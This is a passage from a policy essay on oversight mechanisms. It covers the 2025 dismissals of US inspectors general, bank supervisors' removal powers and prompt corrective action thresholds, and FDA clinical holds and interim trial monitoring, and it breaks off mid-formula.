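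Congress added the 30-day notice requirement in 2008. Barack Obama used the new procedure the next year to remove Gerald Walpin, the inspector general of the agency that runs national service programmes. Some members of Congress complained, but Congress did not change the removal rules for another 13 years.

The 2020 removals had more effect. Donald Trump notified Congress that he would remove the inspectors for the intelligence agencies and the State Department. He also replaced the acting inspector at the Transportation Department with a man who still ran one of that department's agencies. Trump had given Congress little explanation beyond a loss of confidence in the inspectors he dismissed. According to a judge's later account in Law & Crime, this was why Congress began to require detailed reasons in 2022.

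The 2022 amendment also restricted who could serve as an acting inspector. It stopped Presidents from putting an inspector on leave during the notice period unless they found that the inspector posed a threat. Congress closely tailored these changes to what Trump had done in 2020, but a President could still dismiss an inspector for any reason, as long as he gave it in writing.

Joe Biden followed the new procedure in 2024, when he removed the inspector general at the Railroad Retirement Board and told Congress about a misconduct investigation. The Republican senator Charles Grassley still thought the explanation was inadequate.

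### The firings of January 2025

On the night of 24 January 2025, four days into Trump's second term, White House personnel staff emailed inspectors general across the government to dismiss them. The two-sentence emails said the inspectors were "terminated, effective immediately" because of "changing priorities", according to a summary by House Oversight Democrats. The Democrats count 17 dismissals, while the Congressional Research Service counts 18. Eleven of the 13 inspectors at Cabinet departments lost their jobs. Agency heads then cut off the dismissed inspectors' access to computers and buildings.

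Congress had received neither notice nor reasons. Grassley and Durbin, the leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Trump to ask for both. Trump told reporters that he did not know the inspectors, but that some people thought some of them were unfair or were not doing their job. The White House called them "rogue, partisan bureaucrats" in a statement quoted by Government Executive (2025).

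Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued on 12 February. They asked Judge Ana Reyes to declare that they still held their posts, stop the government from obstructing them, and award back pay. She refused emergency relief two days later and did not rule on reinstatement until 24 September, after the Senate had begun advancing nominees for some of their jobs.

FedManager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General* reports that Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law and called the arguments for reinstatement "compelling". Spector quotes her as writing that the inspectors had "deserved better from their government". She still refused to reinstate them. They had to show irreparable harm to get an injunction, meaning harm that money could not later put right. The statute had promised them only 30 more days at work, and she did not think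 losing those days qualified. Reinstatement would also have achieved little, because Trump could have sent Congress a proper notice and dismissed them again a month later.

She did not decide whether the Constitution allows Congress to require notice at all, and paused the case until the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. That ruling ended for-cause protection at the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service considers its effect on inspectors general unclear.

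In July 2026 the two sides were preparing to seek judgment without a trial, and the docket published with the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* showed no appeal of Reyes's decision. The inspectors may still win a declaration or some back pay, but Reyes has already refused to reinstate them.

### What it cost to ignore the rule

If Trump had given notice, the inspectors would have kept their files and staff for another month while Congress studied his reasons. Because he didn't, they were out that night. The only legal consequence may be that the government owes them the pay they would have earned in that month. For an inspector on $200,000 a year, a round figure for illustration, 30 days' pay is about $16,400. For 17 inspectors it is about $280,000, which the Treasury would pay. The bill could grow if a court decided that the removals never took effect, but the President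 would still not have to pay it.

He also faced political damage, but dismissing so many inspectors at once would have caused most of it even if he had waited 30 days. Someone who expects this outcome has little reason to wait.

Reyes's reasoning is conventional, but it makes a short notice period very hard to enforce. The less notice a statute guarantees, the smaller the harm from losing it, and the weaker the case for an injunction. Courts are also slow. The notice period is 30 days, and Reyes ruled more than seven months after the inspectors sued.

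Lisa Cook's right to notice and a hearing has kept her at the Federal Reserve because the President also needs a valid cause to remove her, and a hearing could find that he has none. Notifying Congress before removing an inspector general doesn't prevent the removal unless Congress persuades the President to back down.

The dismissed inspectors may also have been the wrong plaintiffs. The notice period gives Congress time to assess how a removal would affect open investigations, and gives the inspector time to hand them over in good order. When a President skips it, much of the harm falls on Congress and the public, and a dismissed inspector cannot easily claim that harm as her own. A group of senators filed a brief supporting the lawsuit. The Senate could have responded more strongly by refusing to confirm any successor until the notice arrived, but it confirmed replacements, including at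 the Department of Veterans Affairs.

Congress could write into the statute that a removal without notice has no effect, and that the inspector keeps her pay, staff and access until 30 days after Congress receives written notice. A court would then have a specific instruction to enforce, though it might still find that the instruction infringes the President's powers. House Democrats have proposed for-cause protection instead, which looks riskier after *Slaughter*.

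### The offices after the firings

Many of the posts stayed empty. In late 2025 the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a research group critical of the firings, counted 28 offices without a Senate-confirmed head. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service described vacancies as persistently high, partly because of slow nominations and confirmations.

Acting inspectors general can generally serve only until 210 days after the vacancy began. Don Berthiaume became acting inspector general at the Justice Department in October 2025 and had to stop in January because the post had been empty since June, according to Government Executive (2026). Trump later nominated him for the permanent job. Berthiaume has spent his career in inspectors general's offices, and most of the other recent nominees have also worked in one.

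Acting inspectors are easier to replace than confirmed ones. In autumn 2025, Trump reportedly removed the acting inspector at the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whose director had made the mortgage allegation against Cook. The inspector had been trying to give information to Congress and federal prosecutors, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries*.

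The administration has also asked Congress to fund the Cabinet departments' inspectors general at an average of 12% below their 2024 level, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs*. Congress has so far declined to make such cuts overall.

The White House budget office had more success against the inspectors' shared council, CIGIE, which trains their staff and investigates complaints about them. The council wanted $22.5 million for fiscal 2026, with only $1.85 million coming directly from Congress and most of the rest from the inspectors' own offices, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*. In September 2025 the budget office refused to release the council's money, although funds were already in the council's account, and the council closed for more than a month. Its shared library of reports went offline, along with websites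 and hotlines it ran for dozens of offices. The budget office released funding in November.

The best figures on output come from *Oversight diminished* (2026), in which the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service analyzed the offices' own six-monthly reports and federal personnel data. In the first half of fiscal 2026, Cabinet departments' inspectors general issued on average 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports than in 2020–2024.

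| Inspector's office | Change in staff, December 2024 to May 2026 | Change in investigative reports |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | −31% | −55% |
| Education | −28% | −54% |
| Housing and Urban Development | −25% | −59% |
| Average Cabinet department | −19% | −25% |

Some of this decline may be temporary. A government shutdown took up 43 of the 182 days in that half-year, almost a quarter. The Partnership allows for the shutdown when it discusses late publication but doesn't adjust for it when comparing the numbers of reports. The staff cuts probably matter too, because the three offices that lost the most staff also had the steepest falls in investigative reports, which a general shutdown doesn't easily explain. It would take another half-year or two of data to say how much the cuts matter.

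### Whether reporting works by arming others

Supporters of the model can argue that an inspector doesn't need the power to stop anything if she gives evidence to people who have that power. In the second half of fiscal 2024, investigators at four of the offices reported 200 arrests, 189 convictions, and $155 million saved or recovered. An inspector who could halt a programme would share responsibility for how it ran, which would bring back the conflict of interest that Congress wanted to remove.

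A published report is hard to undo, too. In 2025 Paul Martin, the inspector general of the foreign aid agency USAID, released a report warning about the effects of dismantling the agency. Trump fired him the next day, but the warning was already public. In the earlier model, R, the loss from a reversal, is close to zero for a report, although the inspector may still lose their job.

The arrests and convictions are weaker evidence than they look. Investigations mostly concern employees, contractors and grant recipients, and an agency head usually has no reason to protect a contractor who cheats the agency. An inspector who finds wrongdoing by the agency head has to report it to that same person. The Justice Department answers to the same President as the agency head, so the inspector has to rely on Congress and the press.

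Congress can act only on what the inspector manages to learn. NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* reports that in 2025 the Department of Homeland Security delayed or denied its inspector's requests for information more than 20 times in six months, sometimes citing "management preference". Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability* recounts that in March 2026 the inspector, Joseph Cuffari, told congressional committees that the department was impeding a criminal investigation with implications for national security. He had a legal right to the records but still had to ask Congress for help. At the Education Department, the acting inspector complained to the Secretary about "unreasonable denials and delays" and lost her post soon after.

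Better job security would not solve the problem of access. The Government Accountability Office audits agencies for Congress, so its staff do not work for the President. But one employee told NOTUS that the office had dropped plans for a couple of inquiries because they "were not going to go anywhere".

An inspector who is close to the agency's leadership can also decide what everyone else learns. Cheryl Mason, the new inspector at Veterans Affairs, had been a senior adviser to the Secretary she now oversees. She confirmed to NOTUS that she had ended public alerts about urgent problems, which the Secretary's office had found distracting. She also confirmed that she now briefs the congressional committees only when a report comes out, and only if they ask. Draft documents show that she cut sections on the loss of primary care doctors from one report. She told staff the subject was outside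 the report's scope, and she maintains that her office is independent. She may have been right about the scope, but members of Congress who saw only the final version could not judge.

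## Bank supervisors: removing officers and acting at fixed thresholds

American bank supervisors bar dozens of people from banking every year. They can do this themselves, whereas an inspector general who finds a dishonest official has to persuade somebody else to act. Three federal agencies share this work. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. The Federal Reserve supervises the other state-chartered banks and the companies that own banks.

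### How a supervisor removes a banker

The removal power in section 1818(e) of Title 12 of the U.S. Code covers directors, officers, ordinary employees and controlling shareholders. The agency has to establish at least one item from each of the three rows in this table.

| Element | What satisfies it |
|---|---|
| Misconduct | Breaking a law, a final order or a written agreement with the agency; an "unsafe or unsound practice"; a breach of fiduciary duty |
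| Harmful effect | Actual or probable loss or other damage to the bank; actual or possible harm to depositors' interests; a gain for the person |
| Culpability | Personal dishonesty; "willful or continuing disregard" for the bank's safety or soundness |

The culpability test protects people who are merely bad at their jobs. According to the FDIC's enforcement manual, *Removal, Prohibition, and Suspension Actions* (2022), most cases rest on deception, concealment, fraud or theft, and "disregard" means something close to recklessness. The test is easy to meet for a loan officer who secretly lends to his own company, but hard to meet for an executive who honestly makes a terrible bet on interest rates, unless she knew the risk was abnormal or kept ignoring an obvious danger.

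The agency first serves a written notice that states the facts and sets a hearing, normally 30 to 60 days later. A banker who does not attend the hearing counts as having agreed to the removal. Lisa Cook has said she will not attend hers. At the hearing, the agency must show that its charges are more likely true than not. It must issue a decision with findings of fact within 90 days of the final submission of the case. The order takes effect 30 days after the agency serves it, which gives the banker time to go to a federal appeals court. An appeal does not suspend the order unless the court says so.

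The agency both brings the charges and makes the final decision, so the appeals court is usually the first fully independent reviewer. The agency can also suspend the banker as soon as it has served the notice, if this is necessary to protect the bank or its depositors. The banker then has ten days to ask a district court to lift the suspension.

If suspensions leave a national bank's board without a quorum, the statute lets the remaining directors exercise all the board's powers. If every director is suspended, the Comptroller appoints temporary ones.

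A removal order normally applies to the whole industry. The person may not work for any insured bank, credit union or federal banking regulator without written consent, or vote for a bank director, and knowingly breaking the ban can bring five years in prison. The ban is probably a large part of why these removals stand, because a removed banker cannot simply move to another bank or use shares to vote out a director. Sam Altman, by contrast, had an offer from Microsoft within days of his dismissal, and Eldon Klaassen used his shares to remove a director who had voted against him.

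### Who gets banned

The OCC issued 40 removal or prohibition orders in the year to September 2025, according to its annual report, included in the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's Financial Statements* (2026). The FDIC's *Annual Report 2025* lists 32 orders in 2025, 37 in 2024 and 39 in 2023, all by consent, and four new contested cases each year. Most people who face a ban therefore agree to it. Many have already lost their jobs, so they have little to gain from an expensive hearing.

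Neither agency's annual figures show how senior these people were, but the number who were senior executives of large banks is probably very small. In September 2025 the OCC banned five former employees of TD Bank, Wells Fargo and PNC for fraud, theft and misappropriation. Two of them had stolen more than $40,000 from cash machines, according to GRC Report's *OCC's September Enforcement Actions Put the Spotlight on Bank Staff Misconduct*. Four of the five people whose bans the FDIC (2025) published for that October had worked at Truist, another large bank, but the list does not give their positions.

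The people banned include chief executives, mostly of small banks. Reg Report's *OCC bars 2 from banking work; terminates 3 previous orders of enforcement* (2026) names Danny Seibel, who ran the First National Bank of Lindsay in Oklahoma. The OCC had closed that bank in October 2024, 20 months before it announced his ban.

Wells Fargo is the best-known exception among large banks. Its employees, under heavy pressure to meet sales targets, had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In January 2020 the OCC banned John Stumpf, the former chief executive, who also agreed to pay $17.5 million. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the retail bank, accepted a ban in March 2023. Both had left years earlier, so the bans prevented their return rather than removing them from their jobs.

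The record shows that supervisors can readily remove people with little power of their own, but it is much weaker evidence that they could dismiss the serving chief executive of a giant bank against the board's wishes. The counts may understate supervisors' influence, though, because an executive who hears privately that a case is coming may resign.

### The milder measures that come first

Supervisors usually begin in private. Examiners visit a bank, give it confidential ratings and list "matters requiring attention", which are problems its board must correct. The Federal Reserve calls the more urgent ones "matters requiring immediate attention". If the bank does too little, the agency can ask it to sign a memorandum of understanding, which normally stays private too.

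The next measures are public. A formal agreement or a cease-and-desist order can stop a practice, restrict the bank's growth, or make it sell assets or hire qualified managers whom the agency approves. The statute sets daily fines for breaking an order at up to $5,000 for a basic violation and up to $1 million for the worst, before adjustments for inflation. In its 2025 financial year the OCC made 12 formal agreements, issued 11 cease-and-desist orders against banks and fined two banks a total of $450 million. An agency can also remove individuals, and in the most serious cases a bank can lose its deposit insurance or its licence.

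Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite explained the logic of such a sequence in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They drew it as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base because a regulator should use it most, then warnings and fines, and the loss of a licence at the top. Some companies obey the law because they think they should, others only when it is profitable, and the same company may do both at different times. Punishing first makes willing companies resentful, but companies motivated by profit will take advantage of a regulator who only persuades. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommend starting with persuasion, escalating when a company refuses to cooperate, and easing off when it complies.

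The threat of closure at the top makes companies take warnings at the bottom more seriously. If a company risks only a small fine by ignoring a polite warning, it may decide to pay. But if closure were the only sanction, companies would ignore the threat, as the chief executive did in the earlier decision model, because closure is out of proportion to most offences. With intermediate steps, each refusal makes a harsher response easier to justify.

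Ayres and Braithwaite call regulators with enormous powers and gentle manners "benign big guns". One of their examples is the Reserve Bank of Australia, which seldom used its formal powers because banks took its informal requests seriously.

The theory depends on the regulator escalating. If a bank ignores one warning and only receives another, it learns that a severe sanction is unlikely. Escalation also takes time, which a bank in trouble may not have.

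### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. Its parent company's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to about $211 billion in 2021 as customers deposited the money they had raised. The bank put much of it into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise, and most of its deposits were too large for insurance to cover.

After the bank failed in March 2023, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review of its supervision. The Federal Reserve (2023) reported that the bank's board and managers had failed to manage its risks, but that supervisors had also underestimated its weaknesses and had not done enough about those they found. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

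Barr's review shows that the supervisors escalated slowly. In November 2021 they issued six findings about how the bank would cope with large withdrawals, but still rated its liquidity satisfactory. In August 2022 they lowered its management rating and began preparing a memorandum of understanding, which they had not delivered when the bank failed seven months later. Examiners noticed problems with interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding on them until November 2022. The bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of that year, and a public order could have required it to appoint one.

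On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold, and a plan to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and asked for about $100 billion more the day after, when regulators closed the bank. Graduated measures could not have worked at that speed, so the supervisors needed to use theirs in 2021 and 2022.

One explanation is that the supervisors had become too cautious. bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, highlights Barr's conclusion that a shift in policy "impeded effective supervision". Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Such pressure is hard to measure, and Barr was partly judging the policies of a predecessor appointed by a President of the other party. But the pressure they described is consistent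 with the seven months supervisors spent on a private memorandum.

The removal statute would have been a poor substitute for escalation. The bank's managers had taken a disastrous risk fairly openly, disclosing the falling value of the bonds in their financial reports. To remove them, the Federal Reserve would probably have had to prove reckless disregard in hearings that take months.

### Acting at fixed thresholds

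Congress had already tried to prevent supervisors from waiting too long. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent lenders stay open, hoping they would recover, and the losses grew. In 1991 Congress created prompt corrective action, a set of measures that regulators must take when a bank's capital falls below fixed levels. CLMR's *Government Accountability Office Reports On Prompt Corrective Action Framework* describes the framework's aim as minimising losses to the deposit insurance fund.

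Capital is roughly what a bank's assets are worth minus what it owes, so it measures how much the bank can lose before its depositors are at risk. The strictest type, common equity, consists mainly of ordinary shares and retained profits. Tier 1 capital adds certain preferred shares, and total capital adds items such as some long-term debt. Regulators divide each by the bank's risk-weighted assets, in which an ordinary business loan counts in full and cash counts as zero. The leverage ratio is Tier 1 capital divided by average total assets, without risk weights.

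| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 | Common equity | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |

A bank must pass all four tests to count as well or adequately capitalised. It falls into a fifth category, critically undercapitalised, if its tangible equity is 2% of total assets or less.

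Suppose a bank has $1,000 million of assets, $700 million of risk-weighted assets and $80 million of capital, all of it common equity. Its business loans then go bad, and each write-off reduces its assets and its capital by the same amount.

| Losses so far | Capital left | Total capital ratio | Equity to total assets | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $80m | 11.4% | 8.0% | Well capitalised |
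| $20m | $60m | 8.8% | 6.1% | Adequately capitalised |
| $35m | $45m | 6.8% | 4.7% | Undercapitalised |
| $45m | $35m | 5.3% | 3.7% | Significantly undercapitalised |
| $62m | $18m | 2.8% | 1.9% | Critically undercapitalised |

Once losses reach $35 million, the bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, normally within 45 days. It cannot pay dividends, its growth is limited, and it needs permission to open branches or enter new lines of business.

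At $45 million, the regulator must normally impose at least one stronger measure. It can make the bank sell shares, merge or elect a new board, or it can order the dismissal of directors and senior executives who had been in office for more than 180 days when the bank became undercapitalised. The regulator doesn't have to prove misconduct to order these dismissals. A dismissed executive has ten days to petition for reinstatement and must show that keeping her would materially strengthen the bank's ability to recover, whereas under section 1818(e) the agency has to prove its case.

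At $62 million, the regulator must put the bank under a receiver or conservator within 90 days, unless the regulator and the FDIC agree that something else would work better. They must review that decision every 90 days. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised on average in the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it entered that category, the regulator must appoint a receiver, with a narrow exception for banks that are clearly recovering.

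These rules make the threat of closure easier to believe. A supervisor with full discretion may prefer to wait once the crisis comes, and bankers know this. The deadline leaves her with fewer excuses for waiting and makes it harder for a bank's political allies to ask her for more time.

### Why capital falls too late

If a bank's accounts were accurate, closing it with equity at 2% of assets would leave enough to repay every depositor. But in 2011 the Government Accountability Office found that every bank that went through prompt corrective action for low capital after 2008 and then failed had cost the insurance fund money. Their losses were similar, as a share of assets, to those at failed banks that had not gone through the process. The inspectors general of the Treasury, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve also reported that year that the process had started too late to rescue most troubled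 banks.

The thresholds may still have been useful. Some banks probably raised capital early to stay above them, and those banks would not appear among the failures. Regulators also told the Government Accountability Office that the process made closures more orderly.

The main problem is that capital is a lagging indicator. A bank's reported capital falls only when the bank records a loss, which may be long after it made the bad loan. Managers have some discretion over when to recognise that a borrower will not repay, and they have an incentive to delay. By the time reported capital reaches 2%, the real figure may well be negative.

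Silicon Valley Bank is an extreme case because it was well capitalised on paper until it failed, so prompt corrective action never began. At the end of 2022 its parent company reported about $16 billion of equity, but accounting rules allowed it to leave out about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it intended to hold to maturity. Subtracting those losses, and ignoring tax, would have left about $1 billion of equity against nearly $200 billion of assets, or roughly 0.5%, which is far below the 2% threshold.

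The Government Accountability Office recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, tied to unsafe practices, that would take effect earlier. Triggers based on rapid growth or heavy reliance on uninsured deposits would each have flagged Silicon Valley Bank. They would also have flagged banks that never got into trouble, and each false alarm restricts a healthy business. Researchers running clinical trials face the same tradeoff, because stopping early raises the risk of stopping wrongly, and they manage it with statistical rules. A supervisor could reduce the harm from false alarms by attaching only mild measures to the early triggers, such as an extra examination or a temporary limit on growth.

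### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 the agencies have been raising the threshold for supervisory action. In their October *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Aiken and Williams (2025) told Federal Reserve examiners to focus on material financial risks, take proportionate action early, and avoid giving "excessive attention to processes, procedures, and documentation" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). An April 2026 update set a stricter test for enforcement actions over unsafe practices. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) summarises the test as "an abnormally high probability of abnormal harm".

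The Federal Reserve has also closed or downgraded some existing findings to fit the new principles, according to American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*. In November 2025 its governors voted 5–1, with Barr dissenting, to change what large banks need for a "well managed" rating. Ratings have since improved, but this is weak evidence that the banks themselves improved, because the test became easier.

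The OCC and the FDIC went further with a binding rule, which took effect on 2 November 2026. Courts had often relied on a 1966 definition, under which a practice was unsafe or unsound if it was imprudent and its "possible consequences" included abnormal risk or loss. Under the new rule (Federal Register, 2026), a bank's imprudent conduct counts only if it has materially harmed the bank's finances, is likely to harm them materially, or is likely to create a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. The threshold is lower for a private matter requiring attention, which the agencies can issue if such harm could reasonably be expected under foreseeable conditions or if the bank has violated banking law. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

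Critics told the agencies that once material harm is likely, it is often too late to prevent it. They also worried about unlikely disasters. An examiner might struggle to call a 10% chance of losing $20 billion "likely", even though it is as costly on average as a certain loss of $2 billion. The agencies declined to define "likely" as a percentage.

They replied that the new standard could have dealt with Silicon Valley Bank, since examiners in 2022 could reasonably have foreseen a sharp rise in interest rates and issued a finding. This is plausible, but the bank's supervisors did issue many findings and were slow to take stronger action. Under the new rule, failing to fix a matter requiring attention is not in itself an unsafe practice, so supervisors may need new proof of likely harm before they can issue a public order. Alternatively, the statute lets an agency treat an uncorrected poor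 rating for management, earnings, liquidity or asset quality as an unsafe practice.

The reformers have a reasonable point about priorities. Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, said in a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2026) that too many findings concern documentation gaps or committee attendance, which "rarely predict institutional failure". A bank with 31 open findings may not know which one could cause it to fail. But fewer findings will help only if supervisors escalate the important ones faster, and a higher standard of proof makes that harder.

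Staff numbers have also fallen. The OCC's *Key Data & Statistics* lists 3,138 employees in September 2025, down from 3,530 a year earlier. The FDIC lost about a fifth of its staff in 2025, and training a new examiner there takes three years. The FDIC also plans to assign fewer dedicated examiners to banks with $10 billion to $30 billion in assets.

The agencies left the standards for removing individuals unchanged. They had first proposed to apply the new definition to people as well as banks, but commenters pointed out that one person's misconduct would rarely do material harm to a very large bank. An employee who lent recklessly at such a bank could have escaped punishment because the bank could absorb the losses, then moved to a smaller bank and done the same there.

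## Clinical trials: stopping by rule and lifting the stop

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a drug trial merely because it has too little information to judge the risk, whereas bank supervisors usually need evidence of likely harm before they act publicly against a bank. The FDA issues several hundred of these orders, called clinical holds, each year.

### How the FDA imposes a hold

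American law forbids companies from shipping an unapproved drug across state lines. A company that wants to test one on people must request an exemption by filing an investigational new drug application. If the FDA doesn't object within 30 days, the trial can begin, but the FDA can still stop it later.

The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the grounds for a hold. A phase 1 trial usually tests a drug's safety in a small number of people. The FDA can halt one if it exposes participants to an unreasonable and significant risk, if the investigators are unqualified, if their briefing document is misleading, or if the application contains too little information to assess the risks. Phase 2 and 3 trials are larger and test whether the drug works. The FDA can halt them on the same grounds, or if their design is clearly too poor to meet their objectives.

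The FDA can put a trial on hold if information is missing, so the burden of proof falls on the company. For example, animal studies might not support the planned dose, or nobody may have properly studied an impurity. The FDA doesn't have to show that the drug is dangerous, whereas a bank supervisor who removes an officer has to prove misconduct.

A full hold stops every study under the application, while a partial hold stops only some of the work, such as one trial. When a running trial is put on hold, the company cannot enrol new patients. Those already taking the drug normally stop, unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. CancerNetwork's *FDA Issues Partial Clinical Hold on Lorigerlimab Trial in Gynecologic Cancers* describes a typical partial hold. MacroGenics, the drug's developer, had paused enrolment and told the FDA after serious safety events in four patients, including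 one treatment-related death. The FDA then barred new patients but let existing ones stay on the drug.

Unless patients face immediate and serious danger, the FDA must try to settle the problem with the company before imposing a hold on a trial. In its guidance on responding to holds, the FDA reports that discussion can resolve most potential holds. If discussion fails, an official can impose the hold by telephone, and the FDA must explain it in writing within 30 days.

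The FDA's *SOPP 8201* (2026) also requires the letter from the agency's biologics centre, which handles gene therapies and vaccines, to set out the steps the company should take. The director of the clinical division makes the decision. The 2026 version dropped a step in which staff notified senior leadership, so a hold there is now routine work for the people who review the data.

### How a company gets a hold lifted

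The company has to address every problem in the letter. Once the FDA receives a complete response, it has 30 days to decide whether to lift the hold. The company has no deadline for responding, but if all its studies stay on hold for a year, the FDA may make the application inactive.

If the FDA does nothing for 30 days after a new application, the trial can start, but a trial on hold stays stopped if the agency does nothing for 30 days after an answer to the hold. A busy reviewer close to the first deadline therefore has a reason to impose a hold just to gain time. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, described suspicions of this kind in Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023), and complained that the agency's questions always come "at the end of the ninth inning".

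The FDA mostly meets the second deadline. According to its *Performance Report to Congress*, the agency answered 263 of 288 complete responses on time in fiscal 2024, or 91%, against a goal of 90%. The companies that submitted the other 25 had to wait longer, because a hold stays in place when the FDA misses the deadline.

A company that disagrees with a hold can ask for reconsideration through the agency's ombudsman and its dispute procedure, or it can sue. Regenxbio sued in November 2019, saying the FDA had given it neither warning nor a reasoned explanation. The FDA lifted the hold in January 2020. The lawsuit may have helped, or the company may have answered the agency's questions.

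Most companies have good reason to cooperate because they will later need the FDA's approval to sell the drug. The agency can also threaten to terminate the application, which normally requires giving the company written notice and 30 days to respond, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. In the earlier model's terms, a hold has a low C and a low R because nobody loses a job and the FDA can correct a mistaken hold with a letter.

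### How often holds happen and how long they last

In the year to September 2013, the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 new applications and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within the first 30 days. More than half of those became active within a year. Manufacturing and quality problems were the most common reason for the holds.

Pink Sheet counted 380 holds at the drug centre in fiscal 2022, the highest total in 12 years. Of these, 259 were full and 121 partial. The count seems to include holds on trials already under way, so it isn't comparable with the earlier figure of 125.

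At the biologics centre, the share of applications on hold fell from 26% in fiscal 2021 to 8.4% by the third quarter of fiscal 2024, according to RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024). An FDA official credited earlier meetings with companies, new procedures and staff training. But in March 2023, two senior members of Congress also complained to the centre about its holds. The fall could mean that applications improved, that reviewers settled more problems informally, or that they became more reluctant to stop trials. The hold rate alone cannot show which, but it would help to know whether the trials that went ahead later had more safety problems.

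There is less evidence on how long holds last. Harish Venkatesh and Eunkoo Pacifici examined 94 holds from January 2020 to January 2024, which lasted 6.2 months on average, according to CGTLive's *Cell and Gene Therapy Trials Face Disproportionate Amount of Clinical Holds* (2024). They could study only a small fraction of all holds, mainly because only listed companies have to disclose them. Since the FDA usually answers within 30 days, companies probably spend most of the six months collecting data or redesigning the trial, sometimes over several rounds.

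Fear of an FDA hold also creates extra work for companies that never receive one. Karim Mikhail, acting director of the biologics centre, wrote in the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that companies routinely submit too much data because they fear holds, and that phase 1 trials can take two years in the United States but nine months in China. Mikhail was promoting a presidential policy of faster trials, so he had reason to stress the delays, but the incentive he describes is real. The FDA has responded with a pilot programme that pairs companies with research institutions to prepare better applications. It formally announced the programme in September, according to *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* (Wu, 2026).

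### Committees that see the hidden results

In many large trials the patients, their doctors and the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) do not know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo. This prevents their hopes from biasing the results, but it means that a data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians has to check whether the drug is killing people. The committee meets at intervals, compares the groups, and recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial.

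The committee only advises, and the sponsor makes the final decision, as King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024) explains. FDA rules do not require a committee, except for certain research, mostly in emergencies, that is done without patients' informed consent.

Sponsors nevertheless usually follow advice to stop a harmful trial. A sponsor that hasn't seen the results can't easily dispute them. To overrule the committee, it would have to keep giving patients a drug that independent experts thought was hurting them. The committee's members could resign, hospital ethics boards could withdraw their approval, and the FDA could impose a hold. Refusing would probably delay the stop only briefly and expose the sponsor to lawsuits.

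AstraZeneca's American trial of its Covid-19 vaccine is an example of this pressure. In March 2021 the trial's monitoring board wrote to the company and to government health agencies, objecting that the company had announced outdated results. One agency made the complaint public almost immediately. Within days AstraZeneca published updated figures, which lowered the vaccine's estimated efficacy from 79% to 76%. A federal health agency had appointed that board, but in many commercial trials the sponsor chooses and pays the members, which makes them less independent.

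Trials also stop early for many routine reasons, so stopping is not in itself a scandal. *Terminated Trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database* reports that 905 of 7,646 trials with posted results ended early. About two-thirds of those 905 ended for reasons other than the trial's data, most often because too few patients enrolled.

### Why repeated checks need stricter thresholds

At each look at the data, a statistician calculates z, the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference varies by chance. If the drug has no effect, researchers who test once and treat any z outside ±1.96 as evidence of an effect have a 5% chance of a false alarm.

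If investigators test five times as the data accumulate, and stop the first time z passes 1.96, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. This is lower than the 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) that five independent tests would give, because each test includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree. With ten tests the chance is nearly 20%, as James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts.

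The statistician Stuart Pocock proposed using the same stricter threshold each time researchers look at the data. For five looks, the p-value must fall below 0.0158 instead of 0.05. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug has no effect. Pocock's rule makes it fairly easy to stop early on little data. However, a final p-value of 0.03 doesn't count as significant, though it would have if researchers had looked only once.

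Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that starts very high and then falls. With K equally spaced looks, the committee stops at look k if z is above

c√(K/k)

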